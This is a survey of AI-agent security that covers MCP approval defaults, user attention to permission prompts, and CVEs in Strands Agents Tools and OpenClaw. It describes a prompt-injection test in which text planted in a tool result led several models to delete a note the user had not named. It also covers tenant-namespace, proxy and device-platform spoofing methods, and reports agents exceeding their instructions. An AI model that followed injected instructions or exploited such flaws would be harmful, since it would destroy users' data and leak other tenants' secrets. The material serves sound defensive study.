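A larger survey, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), found similar results for applications. It used a language model to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub, and 37.2% had a step that holds a tool call until the user approves it. Most of the others let the user turn servers or tools on and off in advance, then run any enabled tool when the model requests it. Of all the applications, 20.0% had neither an approval step nor a list of permitted tools. In a random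 sample of 30 applications, the researchers agreed with 96.5% of the labels they checked.

Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code, while Yao and colleagues checked whether one is active by default. This may explain why they disagree about 5ire, a desktop assistant. Majeed and colleagues say it asks before each call and offers a choice of always, never or once, while Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. They may also have examined different versions. Nearly a third of the applications in the larger survey are developer tools or background infrastructure, for which a prompt may make little sense.

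### Where 60.7% comes from

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each harness and worked out whether anyone would approve a call under the default settings. They weighted the tools to represent all flagged destructive tools in the eligible repositories and counted every harness equally.

| What happens to the call | Pairs with the 25 applications | Pairs with all 41 harnesses |
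|---|---|---|
| The harness asks the user | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| The server asks through elicitation | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| The server asks some other way, such as a web page | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| A language model in the harness decides | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Nobody approves and the call runs | 60.7% | 74.9% |

Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, and the server asks or refuses in 3.3% of pairs (2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4). Subtracting 3.3 from 64 gives the figure of 60.7%. For all 41 harnesses, the same calculation starts at 78% and gives roughly 75%.

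The result therefore depends mostly on which harnesses are listed and hardly at all on the servers. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share for applications fell to 47.5%. For these seven, they had to rely on documentation. The percentage also doesn't measure how many users or calls go unprotected, because it counts a little-used chat program as much as VS Code. Any one user will be asked about nearly all destructive MCP calls or nearly none. Unless they have changed the settings, someone working in Gemini CLI will be asked every time, and someone working in Cline almost never.

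### The live test

To check their reading of the code, Yao and colleagues ran seven harnesses against a small server that kept a list of notes in memory. The outcomes matched that reading except in the coding agent opencode, where the release they ran lacked the elicitation support they had found in the source.

The researchers then tested prompt injection with four of the development kits and five low-cost models. The user asked the agent to list notes and delete one. The tool that listed the notes also returned a planted instruction, worded in one of four ways, to delete a different note. One version of the server had only a destructive label, and the other also required the confirmation flag. With the second version, the researchers tried planted text with and without a mention of the flag.

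One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never attempted the planted deletion. The other four carried it out in 479 of 960 runs.

| Server and planted text | Runs | Attempted deletions | Completed deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 320 | 180 | 180 |
| Flag required, text does not mention it | 320 | 169 | 127 |
| Flag required, text mentions it | 320 | 175 | 172 |

The label stopped none of the attempts. The flag stopped a quarter of them when the planted text didn't mention it, because the model had to add the confirmation itself and sometimes did not. When the text mentioned the flag, only three attempts failed. An attacker can learn about the flag from the tool's published description, so the last row better shows how well the flag would work against a deliberate attack.

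The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of development kit. Completed deletions ranged from 10 to 215 out of 240 runs among the four models that complied, but only from 105 to 126 across kits. The test provides little evidence about flagship models, which Mellafe Zuvic found are often more resistant. It does show that these kits add no protection of their own by default.

### Three ways to close the gap

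The table shows what Yao and colleagues calculated would happen in the 25 applications under three defaults. The last column measures unnecessary questions, meaning those about tools that the program had flagged but the models classified as harmless.

| Default | Destructive: runs unapproved | Destructive: server refuses | Harmless: user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
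| Every harness relays elicitations | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every harness asks unless the tool is annotated as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The observed refusal rate is 0.7% here and 0.4% in the earlier table because this table includes refusals that come after the harness has asked the user.

Relaying elicitations everywhere would achieve little, because so few tools send them. The second change, asking the user unless a tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive, nearly closes the gap. It applies the defaults that MCP already specifies for missing labels. But it would raise the share of harmless flagged tools that trigger a question from about a third to more than four-fifths because, as Afsar found, so many tools have no labels.

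The 5.4% figure is also too low for destructive tools in general, because it leaves out the ones the program failed to flag. Some of those are labeled as safe. With them included, the unapproved share across all 41 harnesses would be at least 10.6%.

Making every tool fail closed prevents all unapproved calls by making most destructive tools unusable. Eighteen of the 25 applications (72%) do not relay elicitations by default, so a server that requires one must refuse the call in those applications. The actual refusal rate is 71.0% because a few tools can reach the user another way.

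Some of those refusals would make no sense to the user. Gemini CLI, Zed and four other applications show their own confirmation prompts but don't relay elicitations from the server. The user would approve the deletion, and the server would then refuse it because it had not received the approval. Across all 41 harnesses, this would happen in 14.4% of pairs.

Yao and colleagues suggest that MCP let a harness declare that it obtains human approval, so that servers need to refuse only when nobody has asked the user. This declaration would be another self-report, and it would make servers more permissive. It still seems acceptable, because a dishonest harness can already forge the user's answer to an elicitation. The more realistic danger is that a harness makes the declaration accurately and its user then turns approvals off, so the declaration would have to change with the setting.

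Until something like that exists, approval is most effective in the application, as the researchers also advise. A server's author can't know which harness will call the tool, but whoever sets up the harness can require a person's consent for deletions.

### If the server lies

All these calculations assume that the server and harness are honest and that only the model acts wrongly, because of injected text or a misunderstanding. The remaining 5.4% therefore comes from wrong labels on honest servers and does not measure what a malicious server could do.

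Like the dishonest mail server described earlier, a malicious server could falsely label a tool read-only to avoid the confirmation question in any application that followed the second rule. This would leave some users worse off, because six of the applications currently ask regardless of labels and would stop asking about that tool.

The obvious fix is to ask the user about every tool. Among the harmless flagged tools, this would raise the share that trigger a question from 82.6% to 100%, so trusting the labels saves only about one question in six. The saving is probably larger for ordinary search and listing tools, most of which the program did not flag. As a compromise, Yao and colleagues suggest skipping the question only for tools labelled read-only. This catches destructive tools falsely labelled non-destructive, but a malicious server can label them read-only instead.

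### Whether users read the prompts

Yao and colleagues measured whether users get to decide but didn't check if they pay attention. If users approve everything, the drop from 60.7% to 5.4% matters much less than it appears to.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check and reports that users approve 97% of prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

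The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them careless. A prompt to delete a named note is also easier to judge than a shell command. Still, if users of MCP tools did no better than these testers, asking them would stop roughly one dangerous call in seven. The decline over a session is a particular problem for the second rule above, because that rule would add many questions about harmless tools.

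Developers' own accounts support this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common type was access to the internet, external services or connected tools, which 36% often approve this way and which would include most MCP calls.

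Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't mean that learning of incidents causes careless approval, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make people review more closely.

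A harness that prompts for confirmation of every action by default may also lead users to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Because the collection includes only cases where something went wrong, it cannot show how often prompts prevent harm.

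Asking less often, about larger decisions, may work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, though many of the rejected plans may have been poor. An experiment by Yan, described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this approach can go too far. When 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. A harness can also avoid some questions by limiting what a tool can reach. Running commands in a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

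Anthropic's preferred alternative is a second language model that reviews each risky call. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It also acknowledges that the reviewer may be worse than manual review for someone who checks every action carefully.

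The reviewer's design avoids the mistake behind the confirmation flag. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the proposed calls, but the harness removes everything else the agent has written so that the agent cannot argue for its own action. The harness also removes tool results, which keeps out most injected text. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for consent.

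## Strands Agents Tools: tenant and credential settings filled in by the model

A confirm=true flag lets a model claim that the user has given approval. Three security bulletins that Amazon Web Services (AWS) published in July and August 2026 describe the same mistake, in which the model fills in settings that control whose data a tool opens and where it sends the operator's credentials. The bulletins cover Strands Agents Tools, an open-source package of ready-made tools for Strands Agents, AWS's kit for building agents. The operator is whoever builds an agent with the kit and runs it for others.

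The harness shows the model each tool's schema, a list of the arguments that a call may contain. In Strands, as in many such kits, a programmer can turn an ordinary function into a tool, and the function's arguments become the schema. The model can therefore fill in a setting meant for the operator unless the programmer removes it from the schema.

### One label between two customers

AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) covers three memory tools, which store notes from an agent's conversations for use in later ones. When several customers (tenants) share one running agent, their notes can be in the same database, each with a namespace, a text label showing whose it is. The operator meant each customer to reach only the notes under its own label, but the model supplied the label, and nothing else separated the customers.

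Suppose a company runs one mail assistant for a bakery and a law firm. The model's standing instructions are to use the namespace "bakery" whenever someone from the bakery is logged in. A bakery employee asks what the assistant remembers about a flour supplier, and the model calls the memory tool with "bakery" and gets the right notes. Then the employee, or an email that the assistant reads, gets the model to write "law-firm" instead. The tool returns the law firm's notes because no part of the system compares the namespace with the login. The employee's login is genuine, and the database accepts the tool's credential, which has to work for both customers.

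In symbols, let ns(*m*) be the namespace of a note *m*, and *r* the value that the model supplies. A call can reach the notes

{*m* : ns(*m*) = *r*}.

Since the model can set *r* to any label, it can reach every customer's notes, one label at a time.

Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference, meaning that a program looks up whatever record the caller names without checking that the caller is allowed to access it. AWS describes an attacker who is logged in to the shared agent and could read, change or delete another customer's memories, or add false ones. False memories may do the most lasting damage, because a note planted in the law firm's namespace can enter the context of the firm's later conversations. The bakery employee could therefore influence the firm's assistant without contacting the firm.

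OSV's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10 on the CVSS 4.0 severity scale. The credential flaws described below each score 6.9, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-15746* (2026).

### Filling in the namespace from the session

In the safer design, the same request goes through these steps:

1. The bakery employee logs in, and the harness records that the session belongs to the bakery.
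2. The harness looks up the bakery's namespace in its own records and attaches it to the memory tool.
3. The model receives a schema with no namespace field. It can choose an action and write the text to store or search for.
4. The model calls the tool, and the tool adds the bakery's namespace before it queries the database.

If N(*s*) is the namespace that the harness has on record for session *s*, a call now reaches only

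{*m* : ns(*m*) = N(*s*)}.

The model's output no longer appears in the condition. An injected instruction can still make the model search for "law firm", but the search covers only the bakery's notes.

The tool's inputs now come from different parties:

| Field | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| Action, such as store, search or delete | The model |
| Text to store or search for | The model |
| Identifier of a single note | The model, but the tool looks only inside the session's namespace |
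| Namespace | The harness, from the session |
| Database address and key | The operator, when setting up the tool |

The third row is easy to get wrong. If the tool deletes a note by its identifier without also checking the namespace, the model can reach the law firm's notes again.

AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.8.3, but its bulletin does not describe the code change. Callahan (2026), in *AWS Strands Agents Tools Received Four CVEs in 23 Days*, reports that the namespace is no longer an argument and that the operator's code sets it when creating the tool. The byline describes Callahan as a "Forkast mind", so a language model may have written the article. The article's account is at least consistent with AWS's advice that anyone who could not upgrade should use these tools only where every request maps to one fixed namespace.

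The package already used this design in another memory tool, for AWS's AgentCore service. In Strands Agents' description of the package from before the fixes, the developer sets that tool's user, session and namespace when creating it, and the example calls contain only an action and something to store or look up. On the same page, the example call for the MongoDB memory tool includes the database's connection details.

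If the operator sets the namespace when creating the tool, but creates the tool only once at startup and reuses it for everyone, the bakery and the law firm share their memories even without an attack. To keep them separate, the operator has to create a tool for each session or pass the customer's identity with each request. Strands Agents' *State Management* describes "invocation state", which can carry that identity. The application supplies these values with a request, and tools can read them, but the kit leaves them out of the model's context. Tools can also change these values, so a tool that writes the model's text into the wrong one would give the model control of the namespace again.

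Other kits make the same split. Vercel tells developers to put tenant settings, keys and user permissions in a separate context, and to include only what the model should reason about in the prompt. PraisonAI lets a programmer mark an argument as "injected", which removes it from the schema. Embabel's *Tool Call Context* extends the idea to MCP by sending tenant identifiers and login tokens in a request's metadata. A remote MCP server still has to verify who sent the metadata, because a tenant identifier on its own is only a claim by the harness.

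### A credential sent through the wrong proxy

The package's web request tool has a less obvious version of the problem. An operator can give the tool a credential and a list of approved hosts, and the tool attaches the credential only to requests for those hosts. The agent can then use a service without the model seeing the credential. But the model could also choose a proxy, an intermediary computer through which the request travels. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) explains that the tool attached the credential after checking that the request was addressed to an approved host, then sent the request through the chosen proxy, whose owner could read the credential.

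The check was correct about the address, but the operator wanted to control who received the credential, and checking the address ensures that only if nobody else can choose the route. AWS fixed this in version 0.8.2. According to Callahan, proxy settings now come from environment variables, which the operator sets when starting the program. AWS had recommended using environment variables as a workaround, and it advised operators who had stored credentials this way to replace them even without signs of a leak.

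A developer reviewing the schema would probably notice that a namespace controls access, but may overlook a proxy setting because its name suggests a technical convenience. It is better to sort the fields by what a hostile value could change. If it could change whose data the tool touches, who receives a secret or whether a safeguard runs, the harness should set the field.

### The operator's key at the model's address

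The earliest bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-15746* (2026), concerns a memory tool for the search database Elasticsearch. The operator meant the tool to connect to their own database with their own key, but the tool's schema let the model supply the address and the key. When a call contained no key, the tool took the operator's key from the environment and sent it to whatever address the model gave.

As with Hardy's compiler, one operation combined the authority of two parties. The key leaked because the fallback filled a gap in the model's settings with the operator's secret. If the model had needed to supply both the address and the key, it could have sent the notes to the wrong place but could not have leaked a key it didn't have. If the operator had supplied both, the connection would have gone to the right database. Settings that belong together, such as an address and its key, should therefore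 come from the same party.

AWS fixed the leak in version 0.7.0 in July and advised every operator to replace the key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-15746* (2026) listed no known exploitation as of 27 November 2026. In its August bulletin on namespaces, AWS reports that before version 0.8.3 the standalone Elasticsearch and MongoDB memory functions exposed connection settings that an attacker could use to redirect the agent's memory to another database. The July fix therefore probably protected the operator's key but still let the model choose the address in some cases.

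### Hidden fields and missed fields

Removing a field from the schema hides it from the model, but the underlying function may still accept it from another source. AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), a later bulletin on an approval setting in the same package, describes a fix that makes the tool read the setting only from the operator's environment, so no caller can supply it. A harness can also reject any call that contains an argument not in the schema.

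Fixing fields one at a time also leaves others unfixed. AWS published another bulletin on the package on 28 October 2026 (carried in Chinese by thenote.app). It concerns a tool that lists the program's environment variables, in which the model could turn off the setting that masks secrets in the output. By then AWS had been fixing model-controlled settings in this package for more than three months. Checking every argument of every tool in July might have caught this one too.

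### What the operator gives up

Letting the model set fewer fields makes a tool less flexible, because the model can no longer try a second database when the first has no answer, or switch proxies when a site is unreachable. Some developers want this flexibility. For example, a release of OpenSearch tools listed on NewReleases added connection settings to each call "for multi-tenant support". This is safe if the application fills in the settings, but letting the model do so repeats the July mistake.

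The operator also has to write more code. Under the old design, the operator could specify the namespace in one sentence of the standing instructions. The new design needs a table that maps logins to namespaces, code that attaches the right namespace to each session, and tests to confirm that a reused session doesn't keep the previous customer's namespace. The login must also be sound, because if the web page sends the customer's name in a field that the user can edit, the user can make the harness bind the wrong namespace.

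Much of the flexibility can stay if the application, rather than the model, supplies the values. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports flexible namespace variables* (2026) announces such a feature for its hosted memory service. A developer defines up to five keys, such as organization, team or environment, and the application supplies their values at runtime. The service puts these values into the namespace when it extracts long-term memories from a conversation. The operator still has to make sure later searches use the right namespace.

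Some agents legitimately serve several tenants. Suppose an accountant uses one assistant to keep the books for both the bakery and the law firm. With a single fixed namespace, the assistant could reach only one client's notes. The simplest remedy is to have the accountant choose a client on the screen before starting a task, so that the harness can bind that client's namespace as before. This fails only for tasks that need both clients' notes, such as finding every unpaid invoice across the two businesses.

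### Validation as the fallback

For those tasks, the model has to specify the client, and the harness has to check the model's choice. Let A(*s*) be the set of namespaces that the person logged in to session *s* may use. The harness accepts the model's value *r* only if *r* is in A(*s*). According to Callahan, the old memory tools checked only that the namespace had a valid form, so "law-firm" passed no matter who was logged in.

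If this check works, the bakery employee cannot reach the law firm's notes even when the model supplies the namespace. But the field is still useless for the employee, because A(*s*) contains only "bakery" and the model's value either repeats what the harness already has or is wrong. Keeping the field in this case adds nothing and leaves a check that programmers can forget or get wrong.

CraftedSignal's *NoSQL Operator Injection in LangGraph MongoDB Libraries* (2026) describes two database libraries that got such checks wrong. They put a caller's search filter into their queries without cleaning it properly, which let a logged-in attacker get past the separation between tenants. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, the check also has to cover storing, listing, searching and deleting. The proxy flaw was a validation failure too, because the tool checked one value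 from the model but let another value undo the result.

Even a perfect check can't stop the assistant from choosing the wrong client when both are permitted. An email to the law firm could contain instructions to copy the firm's notes into the bakery's namespace, and the check would allow this because both namespaces are in A(*s*). The harness can reduce this risk by letting the assistant read from both namespaces during a joint task but asking the accountant before the assistant writes anything from one client's notes into the other's.

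## OpenClaw device pairing: permissions based on a device's description of itself

Strands Agents Tools let the model fill in settings that controlled what a tool could access. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, had a similar problem with devices. The commands the agent could send to a device depended partly on whether it was a phone or a computer, and OpenClaw relied on the device's own report of its type, even when that report changed.

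### Gateway, nodes and pairing

At the centre of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that connects the model, the user's chat apps and the user's devices. A device that carries out commands for the agent is called a node. A phone might report its location or list calendar entries, and a computer might run programs. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol*, a node connects as follows:

1. The gateway sends a challenge, a value that the node must sign to log in.
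2. The node sends its device ID, its role, the commands it offers and a description of itself. The description includes its platform, such as iOS or Linux, and may include its device family, such as iPhone. The node signs the challenge and some of the other fields with its private key.
3. The gateway checks the signature against the node's public key. The device ID is a fingerprint of that key, so a device can't log in under another's ID without the other's private key.
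4. If the device is new, the owner has to approve it, unless a setting does so automatically. This step is called pairing. The gateway then stores a record of the device and gives it a token for later logins.

The documentation calls the commands a node offers "claims", and the gateway checks them against a list of permitted commands. But each platform had a separate list, and the gateway chose which one to use based on the node's description of itself. In February 2026, a Linux or Windows node could run programs for the agent by default, while an iPhone could not.

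### A phone that reconnects as a computer

According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-32014*, a node sent a new description of itself each time it reconnected, and the gateway accepted it. The signature did not cover the platform or the device family. A device that had paired as a phone could therefore reconnect as a Linux computer and get the Linux list, even though the owner had approved only a phone.

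The gateway's pairing record already included the device's platform. But judging by the code changed in OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): pin paired reconnect metadata for node policy*, each reconnection overwrote the stored platform with whatever the device now claimed.

To exploit this, an attacker needed a paired node's identity and access to the trusted network. The flaw affected every version before 2026.2.26, and GitLab's *GHSA-r65x-2hqr-j5hf* (2026) rates its severity 8.0 out of 10.

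It is less obvious what the attacker gains, because a node runs commands on itself, and someone who controls a phone doesn't need the agent's permission to run programs on it. The danger is probably that the agent, treating the phone as a Linux computer, may send it commands containing private data or act on false results that the attacker returns.

### Signing and pinning the description

OpenClaw's repair has two parts. The first extends the signature to cover the platform and device family:

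| Signed message | Fields under the signature | Fields sent without a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Before (v2) | Device ID, client program and mode, role, requested permissions, time, token, challenge | Platform, device family, offered commands |
| After (v3) | All of the above, plus platform and device family | Offered commands |

The second part is pinning, which means storing an approved value and either rejecting a later value that differs or asking for approval again. When a paired node reconnects, the gateway compares its platform and device family with the pairing record, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. If either differs, the gateway logs a warning and requires a new pairing approval. If both match, it discards the new text and uses the stored text, so the command policy reads the gateway's own record. The repaired memory tools in Strands similarly take the namespace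 from outside the model's output.

Signing alone would not have stopped the attacker described in the advisory, which attributes the vulnerability to the missing signature. Someone who can log in as a paired node can use its private key to sign a false platform value. The gateway also still accepts the old signature format for compatibility, so the attacker could leave the platform unsigned. In that case, according to OpenClaw's documentation, pinning controls the command policy. The new signature mainly protects against someone between the node and the gateway who changes the platform in transit.

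Pinning has a gap for devices that paired before the upgrade. If reconnections had been updating the stored platform, the upgraded gateway would pin whatever platform each device last reported. An owner who suspected an earlier attack would have to check the existing records or pair the devices again.

The comparison may also be too strict. One example message in OpenClaw's documentation, from a different part of the protocol, gives a phone's platform as "iOS 18.4.0". If a node reported its platform in the same format when connecting, every system update would require a new approval. Owners might then start approving requests without checking them.

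### What each check establishes

| Check | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with this device's key made this claim for this login | Whether the claim is true |
| Pin | The claim matches the one stored at pairing | Whether the first claim was true |
| Owner's approval | The owner accepted this device | Whether the owner checked its platform |

Suppose an attacker's device claims to be a Linux computer when it first pairs, and the owner approves the pairing. Every later login will have a valid signature and match the pin, whatever the device really is. In the notation of the earlier test, storing the self-report *r* in the gateway's database does not make it one of the established facts *h*.

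Pinning still helps, because the attacker now has to give the false description while the owner is deciding whether to approve the device. An owner pairing a phone can notice if the request describes it as a Linux computer. This requires someone to look at the request, but OpenClaw can automatically approve new nodes that connect from network addresses the owner trusts. OpenClaw's *Node command policy* explains that this setting is off by default and approves only the device, so its commands still need separate approval.

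Another form of automatic approval, on by default, provides better evidence. The gateway logs in to the new machine over SSH, a standard protocol for remote access, and checks that the machine holds the same device key. This shows that the key belongs to a machine the owner can already log in to, which the node could not prove by describing itself. The check still doesn't verify the platform. That would require evidence from another source, such as a statement signed by the device's manufacturer.

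OpenClaw has since made the platform less important. In June 2026, according to OpenClaw's documentation at the time, a node command was available only if the node offered it and the platform's policy allowed it. By October, the command also had to be in the set that the owner had approved for that node. Running programs is no longer on any platform's default list, and becomes available only after someone approves a request that names it. The gateway protocol requires the approver to have administrator rights. If a node later offers more commands, the new ones stay blocked until someone approves them.

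This is a better basis for permission than the platform. The owner may not be able to verify what a device is, but can decide whether the agent should run programs on it. The reported platform still limits which other commands are available by default, so a false report can affect which ones are.

### Look-alike spellings

Within days of the repair, OpenClaw fixed a bypass. cvelogic's *Unicode canonicalization drift in node metadata policy classification could broaden node allowlists* (2026) reproduces the advisory, GHSA-392f-ggf5-fp3c. A paired node could spell its platform or device family with unusual characters, such as a non-Latin letter that looks like a Latin one. The text passed the pin check, but the command policy put the device in a different class, which could allow it more commands.

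The advisory attributes this to drift between how the pin check and the policy interpreted the same text, and its entry lists the weakness as an "interpretation conflict". The pin check tested only whether the new text equalled the stored text. The policy matched the text against known platforms and treated anything else as unknown. A device that paired under an odd spelling of "iPhone" could therefore look like a phone to the owner and pass every later pin check, while the policy classed it as unknown.

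This mattered because an unknown device had more permissions than a phone. Its default permissions included running programs and using camera and location commands. In the code of the two fixes, the pin check and the old policy both removed surrounding spaces and converted the text to lower case, so the broad default permissions probably did more harm than any difference in how the two cleaned up the text.

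OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): harden node metadata policy classification* changes the policy to remove accents and similar marks before it looks for a known platform, so an accented spelling of "iOS" counts as iOS. The policy doesn't convert look-alike letters from other alphabets, so a device using one is still treated as unknown. The fix protects against those spellings with a new default list of permissions, which excludes running programs unless the owner adds it. OpenClaw released the fix in version 2026.3.1.

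VulnCheck's *Node Reconnect Metadata Spoofing via Unsigned Platform Fields* reports that the follow-up flaw has a severity of 6.9, compared with 8.6 for the first flaw on the same scale. Both flaws let a paired node receive more commands than intended, so the difference may reflect how they were scored more than how dangerous they are. The follow-up flaw is scored as requiring no privileges, although the advisory describes a paired node.

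### One canonical form

A canonical form is a single standard spelling that a program uses in place of all the variants it considers equal. Let *c*(*x*) be the form that the gateway uses to compare platform texts, and *P*(*x*) the set of commands that the policy allows by default for text *x*. Pinning is only reliable if, for any two texts *x* and *y*,

*c*(*x*) = *c*(*y*) implies *P*(*x*) = *P*(*y*).

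The policy must ignore every difference that the comparison ignores. If the comparison treats "iOS" and "IOS" as equal but the policy treats only the first as a phone, a device can change its permissions without triggering the pin. The reverse mismatch is safer. If the policy treats two spellings as the same platform but the comparison does not, the worst outcome is an unnecessary approval request. After the March fix, OpenClaw's two components seem to differ in this safer way, because the published change removes accents in the policy but does not change the pin comparison.

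The simplest way to meet the condition is to interpret the text once, at pairing. The gateway could convert the description to one of a few fixed values, such as "iOS" or "unknown", show that value to the owner and store it. The comparison and the policy would both use the stored value. System updates would not trigger approval requests, because "iOS 18.4.0" and its successor would both become "iOS". The owner would see "unknown" for a look-alike spelling, which is a better warning than a word that looks right.

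A canonical form doesn't settle what an unknown device may do. For the narrowest permissions, its list should contain nothing that a known platform lacks:

*P*(unknown) ⊆ *P*(*x*) for every known platform *x*.

An unknown device should receive only commands that are on every platform's default list. Otherwise, a device on some platforms can gain commands by becoming unrecognizable. OpenClaw's March fix removed the most dangerous case, but unknown devices still received camera and location commands that were not on the Linux or Windows lists. In the October 2026 documentation, only one command, showing a notification, is on every platform's default list. Limiting unknown devices to that command would be inconvenient for someone with an unusual system, but the owner can add other commands by name.

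### Self-declared identity in chat messages

OpenClaw had a similar flaw in the part of the gateway that accepts chat messages. Some messages carry provenance fields, which record where a message came from. OpenClaw reserved certain of these fields for its ACP bridge, a component that connects other programs to the gateway. But as Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33866* (2026) explains, the gateway relied on each client's description of itself at connection to identify the bridge. Any client with a normal operator login could identify itself as the bridge and write the reserved fields.

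OpenClaw fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-41299, in version 2026.3.28. The gateway now requires a verified scope, meaning a permission that it has confirmed for that client. OpenClaw could stop relying on the client's self-description because the gateway could already check what each client was allowed to do. For devices, OpenClaw kept relying on the self-description but made it harder to change.

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, describe a related safeguard, a provenance field that accepts only three origins for a message: an outside user, another session or the system itself. They conclude that outsiders cannot spoof the field because the gateway rejects any other value. This check prevents invented values but doesn't establish that the stated origin is true, so a client that can write the field can still pick a false one from the list.

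### Names that users can change

OpenClaw made the same kind of mistake when checking which people could talk to the agent. An owner can restrict an OpenClaw agent on Slack, a workplace chat service, to an allowlist of users. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) reports that this allowlist could match display names, which users may be able to change. If the owner had allowed "alice", someone else could take that display name and get the access meant for her. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.3 and advised owners who had not upgraded to list Slack's stable user IDs.

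Suwansathit and colleagues found this mistake repeatedly in a study of 470 security advisories published about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by component:

| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels, such as Slack and Telegram | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which programs may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
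| Container sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and links between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The two device flaws and the ACP flaw fall under the gateway, which had the most advisories overall and the most rated high or critical. The Slack flaw falls under the chat channels, though its advisory appeared in July, after the study ended. Advisory counts depend on where researchers looked and how they divided up their reports, so they are a poor measure of how dangerous each component is. For example, OpenClaw supports 15 chat services, and one mistake repeated across them can produce many advisories.

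The detailed analysis of the chat channels uses an earlier snapshot from February with 35 advisories. Thirteen of these involved allowlists that relied on identity fields users could change. In Nextcloud Talk, for example, each user has a permanent ID and a display name, and OpenClaw accepted a match on either. On Telegram, it accepted usernames, which people can give up and others can then claim. An owner who had allowed a friend's username could therefore admit a stranger without changing any setting.

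OpenClaw's developers regarded matching by Telegram username as a feature, so their tests checked that it worked. The fix reversed the test, which now checks that a username does not match. OpenClaw also added a repair tool that looks up the usernames in an existing allowlist and replaces them with numeric IDs. Without this tool, the fix would have locked out people the owner had deliberately allowed.

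Separate code handled each chat service, and each developer decided independently which field identified the sender. Suwansathit and colleagues blame this design for the repeated mistake and argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws. The later Slack advisory supports this, since OpenClaw was still fixing the same mistake in another channel months after the Telegram and Nextcloud Talk fixes. A mistake in a shared function could affect every channel, but developers would only need to find and fix it in one place.

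Their rule is to use identifiers that the chat service assigns and users cannot change. This works for Slack because Slack identifies the account that sent each message and gives that account a stable ID, so OpenClaw only has to read the right field. OpenClaw has no equivalent source for a node's platform. The device ID is stable, but it only identifies a key, which could be on a phone or a computer. Pinning makes the platform as hard to change as a user ID, but the device still chose the value that was pinned.

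## Tool calls and approvals read from conversation history: AgentCore and Google's Agent Development Kit

OpenClaw's gateway accepted a description that a device could rewrite each time it connected. A conversation history can also be rewritten if the harness takes it from a user's browser or from a store that others can write to. The history contains the model's tool calls and the user's approvals as well as what people said. In July and August 2026, Google and AWS disclosed flaws in which their software acted on tool calls or approvals in the history without establishing who had written them.

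### Why calls and approvals are in the history

A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness sends it the conversation again each time. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, treats the conversation as a list of messages, including tool calls and their results. The harness can also use this list to find unfinished tool calls, since a call with no result after it has yet to run.

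A person may take hours to answer an approval request. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a harness whose runtime pauses, saves the tool's name, its arguments and the reason for the call, and sends the user a request. Other kits save nothing on the server. TanStack's *Tool Approval*, a guide for web developers, gives the example of a tool that transfers funds. The browser sends back the message history and the user's decision, and the server rebuilds the paused transfer from both.

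Each entry in the history usually has a label for its author, such as user, assistant or tool, and a fixed layout for its content. Whoever writes the entry sets the label, so any program that can add to the history can write an entry with the model's label and the right layout, and the harness will treat it like one the model wrote.

### The two flaws

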